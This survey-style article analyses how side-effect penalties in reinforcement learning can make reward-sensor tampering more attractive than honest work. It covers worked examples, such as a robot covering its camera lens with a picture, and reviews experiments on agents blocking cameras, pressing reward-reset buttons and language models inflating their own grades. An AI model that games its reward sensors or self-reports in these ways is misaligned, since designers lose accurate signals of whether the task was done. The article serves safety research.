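# How side-effect penalties change an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward sensors

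## Reward sensors, tampering and side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes the world. Researchers proposed such penalties to stop agents from doing incidental damage on the way to a goal, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. An agent tampers with a reward sensor when it changes the link between the world and the readings used to compute its reward, so that the reward goes up although the task remains undone. Faking a reading often disturbs less of the world than doing the task, so a side-effect penalty can favour tampering. Whether it does depends on how the penalty measures change and how heavily it is weighted.

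### Reward and the intended task

These agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total reward. Since the outcome of an action is often uncertain, the standard agent maximizes the expected total. For each plan, it multiplies each possible total by its probability and adds the results, then picks the plan with the largest sum. A plan that yields 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected total of 5, so the agent would choose a plan that always yields 6 instead.

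That rule does not refer to the task, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the number that would encourage it to do what the designer wants. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had already made the same distinction in a set of test environments, each a small grid on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Every environment has a reward function, which supplies the agent's reward, and a separate performance function, which scores what the designers wanted and is hidden from the agent.

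Even a careful designer's reward can differ from the intended goal, partly because success has to be measured. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot can check whether the office is clean only through its own imperfect perception, so a designer may end up rewarding it for seeing no mess, which it can achieve by closing its eyes. The paper also notes that even something as abstract as a board game's score has to be physically represented in a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with enough reach could alter.

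Under Everitt and colleagues' causal test, an agent has an "incentive" to tamper if it can cause some event that raises its observed reward. The term does not imply that the agent has desires. An optimizer good enough to find such an event will tend to cause it, whether or not it has any concept of cheating.

### Two ways to tamper

A typical reward process has two stages. Sensors collect information about the world, and a program (the implemented reward function) turns that information into a number. Everitt and colleagues sort tampering by the stage it affects.

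Sensor tampering corrupts the input to an agent's reward function. In one example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination, and it stops driving. The reward function still works as written, but its input is a false position. The technical literature calls this RF-input tampering, where "RF" stands for "reward function".

Reward-function tampering affects the second stage by changing the program that turns readings into reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could work out how to write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Its sensors may stay accurate, but their readings no longer affect the reward.

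Whether an action counts as sensor tampering depends on what the designer cares about, which a penalty based only on physical change doesn't take into account. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, but nobody would call that tampering. Holding a picture in front of the lens is harder to classify, because the camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues handle both cases by defining tampering as a change that pushes the relationship between the sensor's reading and the *task-relevant* features of the world outside the range the designer intended. A measure of physical change would register the picture only as one small object in a new place.

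*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, still lists "measurement tampering" with sensors and data collection separately from "reward tampering" with the reward function or its calculation. It associates measurement tampering mainly with systems that act in the physical world and reward tampering with systems such as coding assistants. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) extends the concern to agents that rewrite parts of their own supporting code. In these agents, a corrupted component passes from one round of improvement to the next, so the damage can compound.

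An older word, wireheading, covers both kinds of tampering. It goes back to experiments on brain stimulation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre would stimulate themselves compulsively, and such rats kept pressing the button even when that meant neglecting food and sleep. Writers on AI have since used the word in different senses. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applied it to agents that shortcut the reward sensor. In 2021 Everitt and his co-authors mentioned it as a name for tampering with the reward program. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses it for any manipulation of the measurement process, and contrasts it with cases where the reward measures exactly what its designer built it to measure, but that is the wrong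 thing to measure. The word is therefore of little use where the difference between a sensor and a program matters.

Africa and Ting also tested the behaviour by training two small language models to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the model's grade served as its reward, the reward on a summarization task rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. They also prove that tampering is the best choice at every step if it is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward, while honest work always yields less. Under these assumptions, tampering increases the immediate reward without reducing future rewards.

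The closest experiment to this problem is a gridworld in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and collect roughly twice the reward, and agents that plan far enough ahead learn to do this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), using data released by the original team, reports a rate of 91.5% for this behaviour under ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 7.7% for the intended behaviour.

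Neither experiment included a side-effect penalty, and in both, tampering earned more reward than honest work from the start. In the camera gridworld, the cheating agent also moves more boxes than the honest one, so a penalty per displaced box would reduce the incentive to tamper. A side-effect penalty could encourage tampering when tampering earns slightly less reward than honest work but causes much less disturbance.

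### What the penalty was meant to fix

Side-effect penalties are meant to discourage harms that a designer leaves out of the reward function. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, an optimizer will accept a large disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets or walls, and no one can list everything. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing "change to the environment" in general, using what they called an impact regularizer.

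Leike and colleagues built a test for this problem. Their agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved out. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The reward function does not account for the box, while the hidden performance function deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall.

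Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why a general charge might work at all. They divide the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment. Designers tend to get the first part roughly right, since the task is what they are thinking about. The second part has to cover everything else that could happen. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so "do not change much" is a passable, if coarse, stand-in for it. Most proposals then fit one formula. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

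$$R_t - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

where

- $R_t$ is the reward before the penalty;
- $s_t$ is the state of the world;
- $b_t$ is the baseline, the state with which the formula compares it (for instance, the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing);
- $d$ is the deviation measure, a rule that turns the difference between the two into a number;
- $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, zero or larger.

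Lindner and colleagues use $R$ for the reward that the designer specified. For an agent whose reward depends on sensors, the observed reward takes the place of $R$, and the incentive to tamper follows from that substitution.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two tasks. In one, an agent must cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette. Both tasks give the agent a reason to break something irreversibly, so a strict ban on irreversible change would forbid making the omelette as well as breaking the vase. A penalty can deter the agent from breaking the vase while still allowing the omelette. Suppose the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 extra point, the omelette is worth 20, and the weighted penalty for either breakage is 5. The agent then walks around the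 vase and breaks the eggs.

Designers choose $\lambda$ by trial and error. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said that the default method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent starts to act. The designer hopes that useful, careful behaviour will appear before careless behaviour does. Krakovna called the method ad hoc and noted that lowering the weight in large steps could skip the good range. She also described the reward function as specifying what the agent should do and the penalty as specifying what it should not do.

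That division relies on the reward. Krakovna and colleagues justify the trade between reward and penalty by saying that the task reward indicates whether the agent has achieved its objective. If the agent can fool the reward sensor, the reward indicates this only as long as the agent leaves the sensor alone. Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. If the agent can collect its reward from a faked reading, the work itself is unnecessary for the reward, and for an agent optimizing that reward, the intended task starts to resemble a side effect.

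### The sorting robot

In a small invented example of the conflict, a robot must sort three items and cannot unsort any of them. A program computes the robot's reward from a camera's image of the items. Instead of sorting, the robot can stick a picture of sorted items over the lens.

Sorting all three items brings a total observed reward of 10. The picture brings 9 on average, because it slips now and then and the camera briefly records the unsorted items behind it. Doing nothing brings 0. The robot steers by other sensors, so covering this camera costs it nothing else. (Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent which shares its reward function's view has some reason to keep that view clear. The example removes that reason.)

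The trick has precedents. Everitt and colleagues describe a gridworld in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which they compare to little pictures taped to a camera lens. It collects the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal. The Alignment Forum page *environmental goals* describes a similar case, in which an AI puts a television screen in front of its own sensor because showing the image of an apricot is easier than finding one.

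Without a penalty, the sorting robot sorts, because 10 is more than 9. The numbers are chosen to give that result, so if the robot switches to the picture once a penalty is in place, the penalty is the cause.

We now add the penalty, writing $I_{\text{sort}}$ for the measured impact of sorting (the deviations from the baseline, summed over the whole episode) and $I_{\text{pic}}$ for that of the picture.

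| Plan | Total observed reward | Total after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the three items | 10 | $10 - \lambda I_{\text{sort}}$ |
| Cover the lens with the picture | 9 | $9 - \lambda I_{\text{pic}}$ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row assumes that doing nothing leaves the world at the baseline. The two open impact figures depend on how the penalty is designed. Sorting makes three permanent changes to the world, while the picture makes one small change to a lens, and some designs may not register the lens at all.

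Like making the omelette in the earlier comparison, sorting requires irreversible change and earns enough reward to justify it. But the omelette maker couldn't get most of the reward without breaking eggs, while the robot can get most of its reward from the picture without sorting. Sorting is worth 10 points more than doing nothing but only 1 point more than the picture, and a designer who sets $\lambda$ by watching for the first sign of activity compares the robot only with an idle one. The question is which of the three totals is largest for each value of $\lambda$ and each way of measuring impact, and in particular which plan the robot adopts first as $\lambda$ decreases.

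Researchers have mostly studied side effects and reward tampering separately. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects and reward hacking (their broader term for collecting reward in ways that defeat the designer's intent) as two problems with two sets of remedies. They did suggest that a method for making an agent indifferent to chosen variables, such as its own reward function, seemed connected to avoiding side effects. Leike and colleagues gave the two problems separate test environments. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the most detailed treatment of tampering, covers only goals that arise from maximizing reward and explicitly leaves side effects to future work. A lack of contact between the fields hardly explains the omission, since Krakovna and Ramana Kumar co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 paper on penalties.

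## When a penalty makes tampering the better choice

Relative reachability, the deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from the baseline. For the sorting robot, sorting puts seven-eighths of the possible states out of reach and the picture puts half of them out of reach, so the measure can give impacts of 0.875 and 0.5. Given these impacts, the robot's choice depends only on the penalty weight $\lambda$.

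Tampering beats honest work when its observed reward minus $\lambda$ times its impact is the larger total:

$$9 - 0.5\lambda > 10 - 0.875\lambda$$

This simplifies to $0.375\lambda > 1$, so the picture scores higher than sorting once $\lambda$ passes about 2.67. It scores higher than doing nothing when $9 - 0.5\lambda > 0$, or $\lambda < 18$. The robot therefore sorts at weights below about 2.67, covers the lens between there and 18, and does nothing above 18.

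| Penalty weight | Sort | Cover the lens | Do nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.125 | 8.5 | 0 | Sort |
| 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 0 | Cover the lens |
| 12 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | Cover the lens |
| 20 | −7.5 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Suppose the designer lowers the weight from a high starting value until the robot acts, as Krakovna described. The robot first acts when the weight falls just below 18, and it fakes the sorting. The camera reports sorted items most of the time and the observed reward is 9 out of a possible 10, so the designer has little reason, based on the reward record, to keep lowering the weight. She would have to cut it by another 85% before the robot sorted anything.

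### The reward-to-impact rule

The example follows a general rule, which comes from the penalty formula by algebra and not from any experiment. Take a finite set of plans, where plan $i$ has observed reward $R_i$ and measured impact $I_i > 0$, and let doing nothing have zero reward and zero impact. Plan $i$ beats doing nothing exactly when

$$R_i - \lambda I_i > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda < \frac{R_i}{I_i}.$$

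The fraction on the right is the plan's reward-to-impact ratio, and the plan stops being worthwhile when $\lambda$ reaches it. If $\lambda$ is above every plan's ratio, the agent does nothing. If $\lambda$ lies between the highest ratio and the second highest, the agent chooses the plan with the highest ratio, because only that plan beats doing nothing. That plan is therefore the last to remain worthwhile as $\lambda$ rises and the first the agent adopts as $\lambda$ falls from a high value. The ratio is 18 for the picture and about 11.4 for sorting.

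The ratios also settle whether a tampering range exists at all when honest work has both the higher reward and the higher impact. Write $H$ for honest work and $T$ for tampering. Tampering overtakes honest work at

$$\lambda = \frac{R_H - R_T}{I_H - I_T},$$

and multiplying out shows that this value lies below $R_T/I_T$ exactly when $R_T/I_T > R_H/I_H$. Rescaling the impact measure makes no difference. If every impact doubles, every threshold halves, and the agent passes through the same plans in the same order.

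A plan with positive reward and no measured impact has no finite ratio of reward to impact, so no penalty weight can deter it. If the penalty did not count the picture as an impact, the robot would switch to using the picture at a weight of about 1.14 and keep using it at any higher weight.

Raising the weight can never move an agent to a plan with more impact. Suppose plan $a$ is best at weight $\lambda_1$ and plan $b$ is best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Then

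$$R_a - \lambda_1 I_a \ge R_b - \lambda_1 I_b \quad\text{and}\quad R_b - \lambda_2 I_b \ge R_a - \lambda_2 I_a.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(I_a - I_b) \ge 0$, so $b$ has no more impact than $a$. A heavier penalty can therefore make the robot switch from sorting to the picture, but not from the picture to sorting.

A designer could respond by keeping the weight low, but then the penalty may not prevent the side effects she wanted it to prevent. Suppose the robot can save time by knocking over a vase while it sorts, which earns 1 extra point of reward and adds 0.25 to the measured impact. Walking around the vase is better than breaking it only if the weight exceeds 4. But the robot sorts and breaks the vase at weights up to 3.2, then covers the lens from 3.2 to 18, so it doesn't sort carefully at any weight. It would do so at some weights only if breaking the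 vase added more than 0.375 to the measured impact.

### When tampering pays more from the start

In the examples above, tampering earns slightly less than honest work before the penalty. But tampering often earns more, as in the camera gridworld, and a penalty might help in those cases. Suppose another form of tampering earns the robot 12 points and puts fifteen-sixteenths of the states out of reach, which gives it an impact of 0.9375. That is more impact than sorting has, so a heavier penalty narrows its lead over sorting.

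No penalty weight makes the robot sort. The trick's reward-to-impact ratio is 12.8, compared with 11.4 for sorting, so the robot tampers at every weight below 12.8 and does nothing at every weight above it. Sorting matches the trick's total only at a weight of 32, where both plans total −18 and the robot has already stopped acting.

Even when a penalty assigns tampering a higher impact than sorting, there may be no weight at which the robot sorts. Tampering brings 1.2 times the reward of sorting, so its impact must be more than 1.2 times as large, or more than 1.05, for the robot to sort at any weight. If tampering had an impact of 1.25, for instance, the robot would sort at weights between about 5.3 and 11.4.

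### A budget instead of a weight

A designer can also limit impact with a budget. The agent then maximizes observed reward among the plans whose impact stays under a cap, and it receives no penalty for impact below the cap.

With the original picture, a cap of 0.6 permits the picture (0.5) but not sorting (0.875), so the robot covers the lens. The robot does nothing when the cap is below 0.5, covers the lens when it is at least 0.5 but below 0.875, and sorts when it is 0.875 or higher. If a designer raises the cap gradually from zero, the robot will again cover the lens before it sorts.

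A cap between 0.875 and 0.9375 allows sorting but forbids the 12-point trick, so the robot sorts. No penalty weight could achieve this. A weight can select a plan only if no mixture of other plans offers more reward for the same average impact, whereas a cap can select any plan that earns more than every other plan of equal or lower impact. The range of caps that makes the robot sort is narrow, though, and the designer would have to know where it lies.

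It also disappears if the cap applies only to average impact, as cost limits in reinforcement learning commonly do. The robot could then use the trick in fourteen runs out of fifteen and do nothing in the other. Its average impact would be 0.875, the same as for sorting, but its average reward would be 11.2 instead of 10.

A low impact budget can lead an agent to tamper where a penalty weight would not. Suppose a poor fake earns 1 point with an impact of 0.05, and a sorting plan earns 10 points with an impact of 0.4. Sorting earns more points per unit of impact, so an agent adopts it first as the penalty weight falls. Under a rising budget, the agent adopts the fake once the cap reaches 0.05 and keeps using it until the cap reaches 0.4.

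### Tampering at every step

The sorting robot chooses one plan for a whole episode, but Africa and Ting's proof is about an agent that can tamper again at every step. If tampering earns a reward of 1 per step and honest work earns at most $r$, the agent gives up at least $1 - r$ on each honest step.

Their proof has no penalty in it, but adding one is straightforward. Let each tampering step have impact $i_T$ and each honest step have impact $i_H$. The advantage of tampering per step becomes

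$$(1 - r) + \lambda(i_H - i_T).$$

If honest work has a larger impact than tampering, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases tampering's advantage until doing nothing beats both. If tampering has the larger impact, its advantage falls to zero at $\lambda = (1-r)/(i_T - i_H)$. If the impacts are equal, the penalty does not affect the choice between them.

In the experiment with self-grading language models, writing a high grade affects the world no more than writing a low one, so a general impact penalty would not change the incentive to inflate grades.

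The size of $1 - r$ may also explain a difference between tasks. When models' self-grades set their reward, the average grade exceeded actual accuracy by about 0.92 on summarization but only about 0.20 on judging whether film reviews were positive. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed payoff is more attractive on an ambiguous task, where honest work has a lower expected reward. Part of the summarization gap has another cause, because models whose self-grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55.

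Mistral-7B, one of the two models, reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. A learner can therefore collect reward from both the task and tampering, a third plan that the sorting robot lacked.

### Metoyer's reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case where the best plan is to both tamper and do the task, and then penalized the tampering. The main environment is a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and faster solutions earn more.

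The agent also receives a "satiation" reward based on three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent meets it. The sum of the squares of the three needs is called the drive. The reward at each step is the previous drive minus the new one, so it is negative when the drive rises. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so their total can't exceed the starting drive, which is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$.

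One of the agent's seven actions normally has no effect. In the tampering runs, it sets all three needs to zero, so the agent receives the whole remaining drive as reward at once. This is sensor tampering because the need levels that the reward program reads no longer depend on what the agent has done in the grid.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in four settings with 20 random seeds each (a seed fixes the chance events in one training run). Agents with the reset action learned to solve the task on 2 of 80 seeds, compared with 71 of 80 on the same seeds without it. In another grid task, agents succeeded on 0 of 20 seeds with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. The satiation reward helped as long as the agent could not fake it. In one setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task on 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the satiation reward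 raised this to 20, and adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1.

Yet the agent could earn more reward by completing the task than by giving up. An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid with the reset action available, and in every layout the best route he tried that reached the goal returned at least 1.46. On these routes, the agent presses reset once or twice and then goes to the goal.

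He also calculated the optimal policy on a smaller grid, leaving out the need for new views, to find the penalty per press at which pressing stops being worthwhile. The threshold was 0.0114 when needs grow slowly (by 1/160 per step) and 0.035 when they grow faster (by 1/40). The optimal policy reached the goal at every penalty. He then trained PPO agents under slow growth with four different penalties.

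| Price per press | Seeds solved, of 20 | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.01 on the reset action, just under the calculated threshold, barely helped. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent solved the task again in every seed, although it learned more slowly than without the reset action, and in seven seeds it still pressed reset at least once per episode. In a forecast fixed before training, Metoyer had predicted that the agent would solve the task in only 3 of 20 seeds at 0.1. He tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the learner's actual threshold could be anywhere in that range.

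The price is a penalty whose impact measure counts only presses of the reset. Under such a measure the honest route has no impact, and a higher price can only discourage tampering. A general side-effect penalty would also charge for moving the key and opening the door. Suppose it made a single charge of $\lambda$ for each of these and did not register the needs. Under slow growth, the solving route on the least favourable layout would be worth about $1.48 - 2\lambda$, while pressing the reset and ignoring the door would still be worth 0.75. Above a weight of roughly 0.37, the best plan on that layout would be to give up the task. (This is a calculation from Metoyer's figures. He did not train agents with such a penalty.)

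### Why the learner failed when the optimum did not

Metoyer's explanation, which he presents as an untested hypothesis, starts from how an untrained agent behaves. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps its needs close to zero and collects most of the 0.75 without any skill. The agent then has little left to learn from the satiation reward except when to press. The reward for reaching the goal is larger but rare, and PPO rescales its learning signal within each small batch of experience, so frequent small rewards from pressing may outweigh an occasional success.

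Several of Metoyer's measurements fit this account. All but one of the 80 seeds reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 of two million training steps. But of the 77 seeds that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first made measurable progress on the task. The final agents still acted almost at random, and under slow growth they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. They had never learned to use the key, rather than having become fixated on the button. When Metoyer replayed them, they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward but less than half of the total return available from solving the task.

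The hypothesis could also explain why a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough. With that penalty, an untrained agent that presses 91 times at random loses 9.1 points, far more than the 0.75 it can gain, so it quickly learns to avoid the reset. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents in the experiment pressed about 27 times per episode and lost only 0.27 points. On this reading, the penalty needed to deter a learning agent depends on how often it presses early in training, and could be well above the penalty that deters an optimal agent.

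The role of rescaling remains unclear. When Metoyer turned it off, agents with the reset action still failed, but so did agents trained on the task reward alone, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of rescaling. He also used the same PPO settings almost throughout, including the one that encourages random exploration, so a differently tuned learner might not get stuck.

The failure recurred in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), where an automated search, rather than a person, chose how strongly the reward should respond to events such as picking up an object. The search ran without a reset action and selected rewards that helped agents learn. When Metoyer added a free reset and retrained agents on the key-and-door task with the selected reward, their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

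Language models can similarly settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they find the safe one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. Because the models settled early in this way, training raised the observed reward without improving the hidden performance score. Encouraging more random exploration did not solve the problem. Metoyer points out one difference, which is that the unsafe shortcut in at least one of those gridworlds earns more of the reward that training optimizes.

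### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Comparing totals assumes that the agent picks the plan with the highest penalized reward. Alex Turner, who devised the attainable-utility penalty, objects that training does not generally produce such agents. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent need not come to seek it. A robot that earned reward by sorting would have learned to sort, and it might understand that covering the lens would raise its reward but have no inclination to cover it.

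*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the dispute that followed. Turner held that reward becomes an agent's goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to more powerful future systems. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They disagreed partly about which algorithms matter, since Turner's argument concerned methods like PPO, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

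The comparison applies directly to an agent that plans by searching for the action sequence with the highest penalized total. For a PPO-style learner, it only shows which behaviour earns more reinforcement once the learner has tried both. At a weight of 4, a robot that covers the lens with the picture during training collects 7 and one that sorts collects 6.5, so training slightly favours covering the lens. A robot that never tries covering the lens receives no such push. But tampering is often easier to discover by chance than the task, because it may take one action while the task takes a long sequence.

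Metoyer's agents clearly did not maximize reward, which supports Turner on one point. But the option to tamper still ruined their training, even though a reward maximizer would have solved the task.

The objection also applies to the penalty. If reward does not give an agent a goal, subtracting a penalty for impact does not make it averse to impact either. A designer who expects the penalty to stop the robot from breaking vases is relying on the same training process that could teach it to cover the lens.

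### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to combine a general side-effect penalty with an action that tampers with the reward sensor. Three papers come close, each using a different kind of penalty.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) penalized the agent only for concealment. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor counted covered dirt as clean. When trained on the sensor's reward, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each piece the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. Hiding a piece earns 1 point, so its reward-to-impact ratio is 1 under this measure, and a penalty weight of 2 makes hiding worse than doing nothing. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered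 two of the four pieces.

This result depended on both the charge and recorded runs of honest cleaning, which the penalized robot also learned from. In an earlier version, the robot's behaviour drifted back towards that of the unpenalized robot as new experience gradually overwrote those recordings. The final robot also ended its run holding a piece of dirt that the sensor had already counted as cleaned. This may be because the learner discounts later rewards by 5% per step, so a charge of 2 that arrives fourteen or more steps after the pickup weighs less than the 1 point gained.

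Osei also proves that if a budget lets the robot hide or abandon at most $K$ pieces of dirt, the number it disposes of can fall short of the sensor's count by at most $K$ in any episode. A general impact budget does not guarantee this, because it would also count the dirt that the robot carries to the bin.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalized distance from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that already does the task moderately well. In one of their tests, a gridworld robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. Without a penalty, the robot's true reward was 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy. With the best version of the penalty, it reached 9.17, but they picked the best of several penalty weights by true reward, which a designer normally cannot see.

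The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the difference from the sorting robot. Watering more is a small departure from a policy that already waters tomatoes, while standing in the sprinkler is a large one. But if the penalty measures departures from doing nothing, watering also counts as a departure, and standing in the sprinkler may be a smaller one.

Even with a working reference policy, sometimes no penalty weight works. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this by scoring three ready-made policies in each of four gridworlds: a cautious reference, one trained on the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. This is the sorting robot's problem with the reference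 policy in place of inaction. When the exploit earns more and is also further from the reference, a suitable weight exists only if the intended policy gains more observed reward per unit of distance than the exploit does.

Often the test found no suitable penalty weight. In a tomato gridworld with a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato, three of the four versions of the test found no suitable weight in any of ten seeds, and the fourth found a suitable weight in three of the ten. In a gridworld where a switch alters the reward for moving rocks, no version found a suitable weight. But in a third gridworld, two versions found one in every seed.

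These percentages are reliable only if the code does not repeat an error in the paper's derivation, where one inequality has its sign reversed. Opryshko and colleagues also ranked fixed policies and did not train any agent under the penalty. An agent trained that way might settle on a compromise that differs from all three policies, which could explain why Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with tomatoes.

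## The baseline and whether the sensor counts as part of the world

The simplest deviation measure is the share of features that differ between the actual state and the baseline. Suppose the designer describes the sorting robot's world with four yes-or-no features: one for whether each of the three items is sorted, and one for whether something covers the lens. Sorting changes three of the four, an impact of 0.75, and the picture changes one, an impact of 0.25. If each change counts once, the robot sorts at penalty weights below 2, covers the lens between 2 and 36, and does nothing above 36. (These thresholds, like the others below for this robot, are calculations from published definitions and not experimental results.)

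The designer can shift the thresholds by describing the same room differently. If she recorded the shelf, position and orientation of each item, sorting would change nine of the ten features, while covering the lens with the picture would change only one. The robot would then cover the lens at weights from 1.25 to 90. If the lens instead counted for as much as all three items together, both plans would have an impact of 0.5, and the robot would sort at every weight below 20. Amodei and colleagues warned early on about this sensitivity, using the example of a spinning fan, which can be represented as a constant part of the environment or a constantly changing one.

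In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a very long list of coarse variables, nicknamed "twenty billion questions". Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give air pressure in Dhaka and a stock exchange's closing price as possible entries. They also suggest, as one option, scoring only the largest single difference on the list. With yes-or-no features, sorting and the picture then both have an impact of 1, so the penalty no longer favours the picture and the robot sorts at every weight below 10. But once the robot has sorted one item, wrecking the rest of the room would not increase its penalty.

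In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with a feature-counting penalty. The agents build or remove patterns on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and they lose $\lambda$ points for each cell that no longer matches its starting state. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty struck a reasonable balance on static levels, though side effects remained considerable. With higher values, the agents came closer to doing nothing.

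The SafeLife penalty exempts the cells that the task is about. Wainwright and Eckersley reason that penalizing changes to those cells would only lower the reward for the task, which makes little difference after rescaling. That reasoning fails if the agent can fake its reward, because the penalty on the real items then applies only when the agent does the task. If the designer exempts the items but penalizes changes to the lens, sorting incurs no penalty, and each increase in the penalty's weight increases its advantage over using the picture. However, the designer has to know beforehand which features the task should change, and the penalty no longer protects the items from damage.

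### A lens missing from the state description

If the state description leaves out the lens, sorting changes all three remaining features and has an impact of 1. Covering the lens with the picture has no measured impact, so the robot does this at every penalty weight above 1.

A designer could easily make this omission, partly because standard advice favours coarse descriptions. Lindner and colleagues explain that many environments are so sensitive that almost any action alters their fine details, so penalising those details would stop the agent from acting at all. A coarse description would leave out a detail like a scrap of paper on a lens. Armstrong and Levinstein expected a long list to work because an AI could hardly have a large impact without disturbing most of it. Such a list protects against sweeping change, but an agent can fake a reading and earn the full reward while disturbing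 almost nothing.

Some recent designs deliberately limit which parts of the world count toward side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme for pricing AI agents' actions. It counts an action as having side effects only if the action changes a component named in a contract, such as a ledger, a database or a set of security permissions, so an agent could corrupt an unlisted sensor without being charged. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change freely and instantly, so tampering that it could undo this way would escape the charge even if the contract named the sensor.

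Listing the lens is not enough if nothing can detect that it is covered. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that an agent's state representation and sensors determine which of its side effects it can observe. The sorting robot would need a way to check the lens without using the camera. If the penalty also used the camera to track the state of the items, the picture would falsify those features too.

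### Three baselines

The share of changed features also depends on the state with which the penalty compares the world. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

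None of these baselines describes what the designer wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses a baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance.

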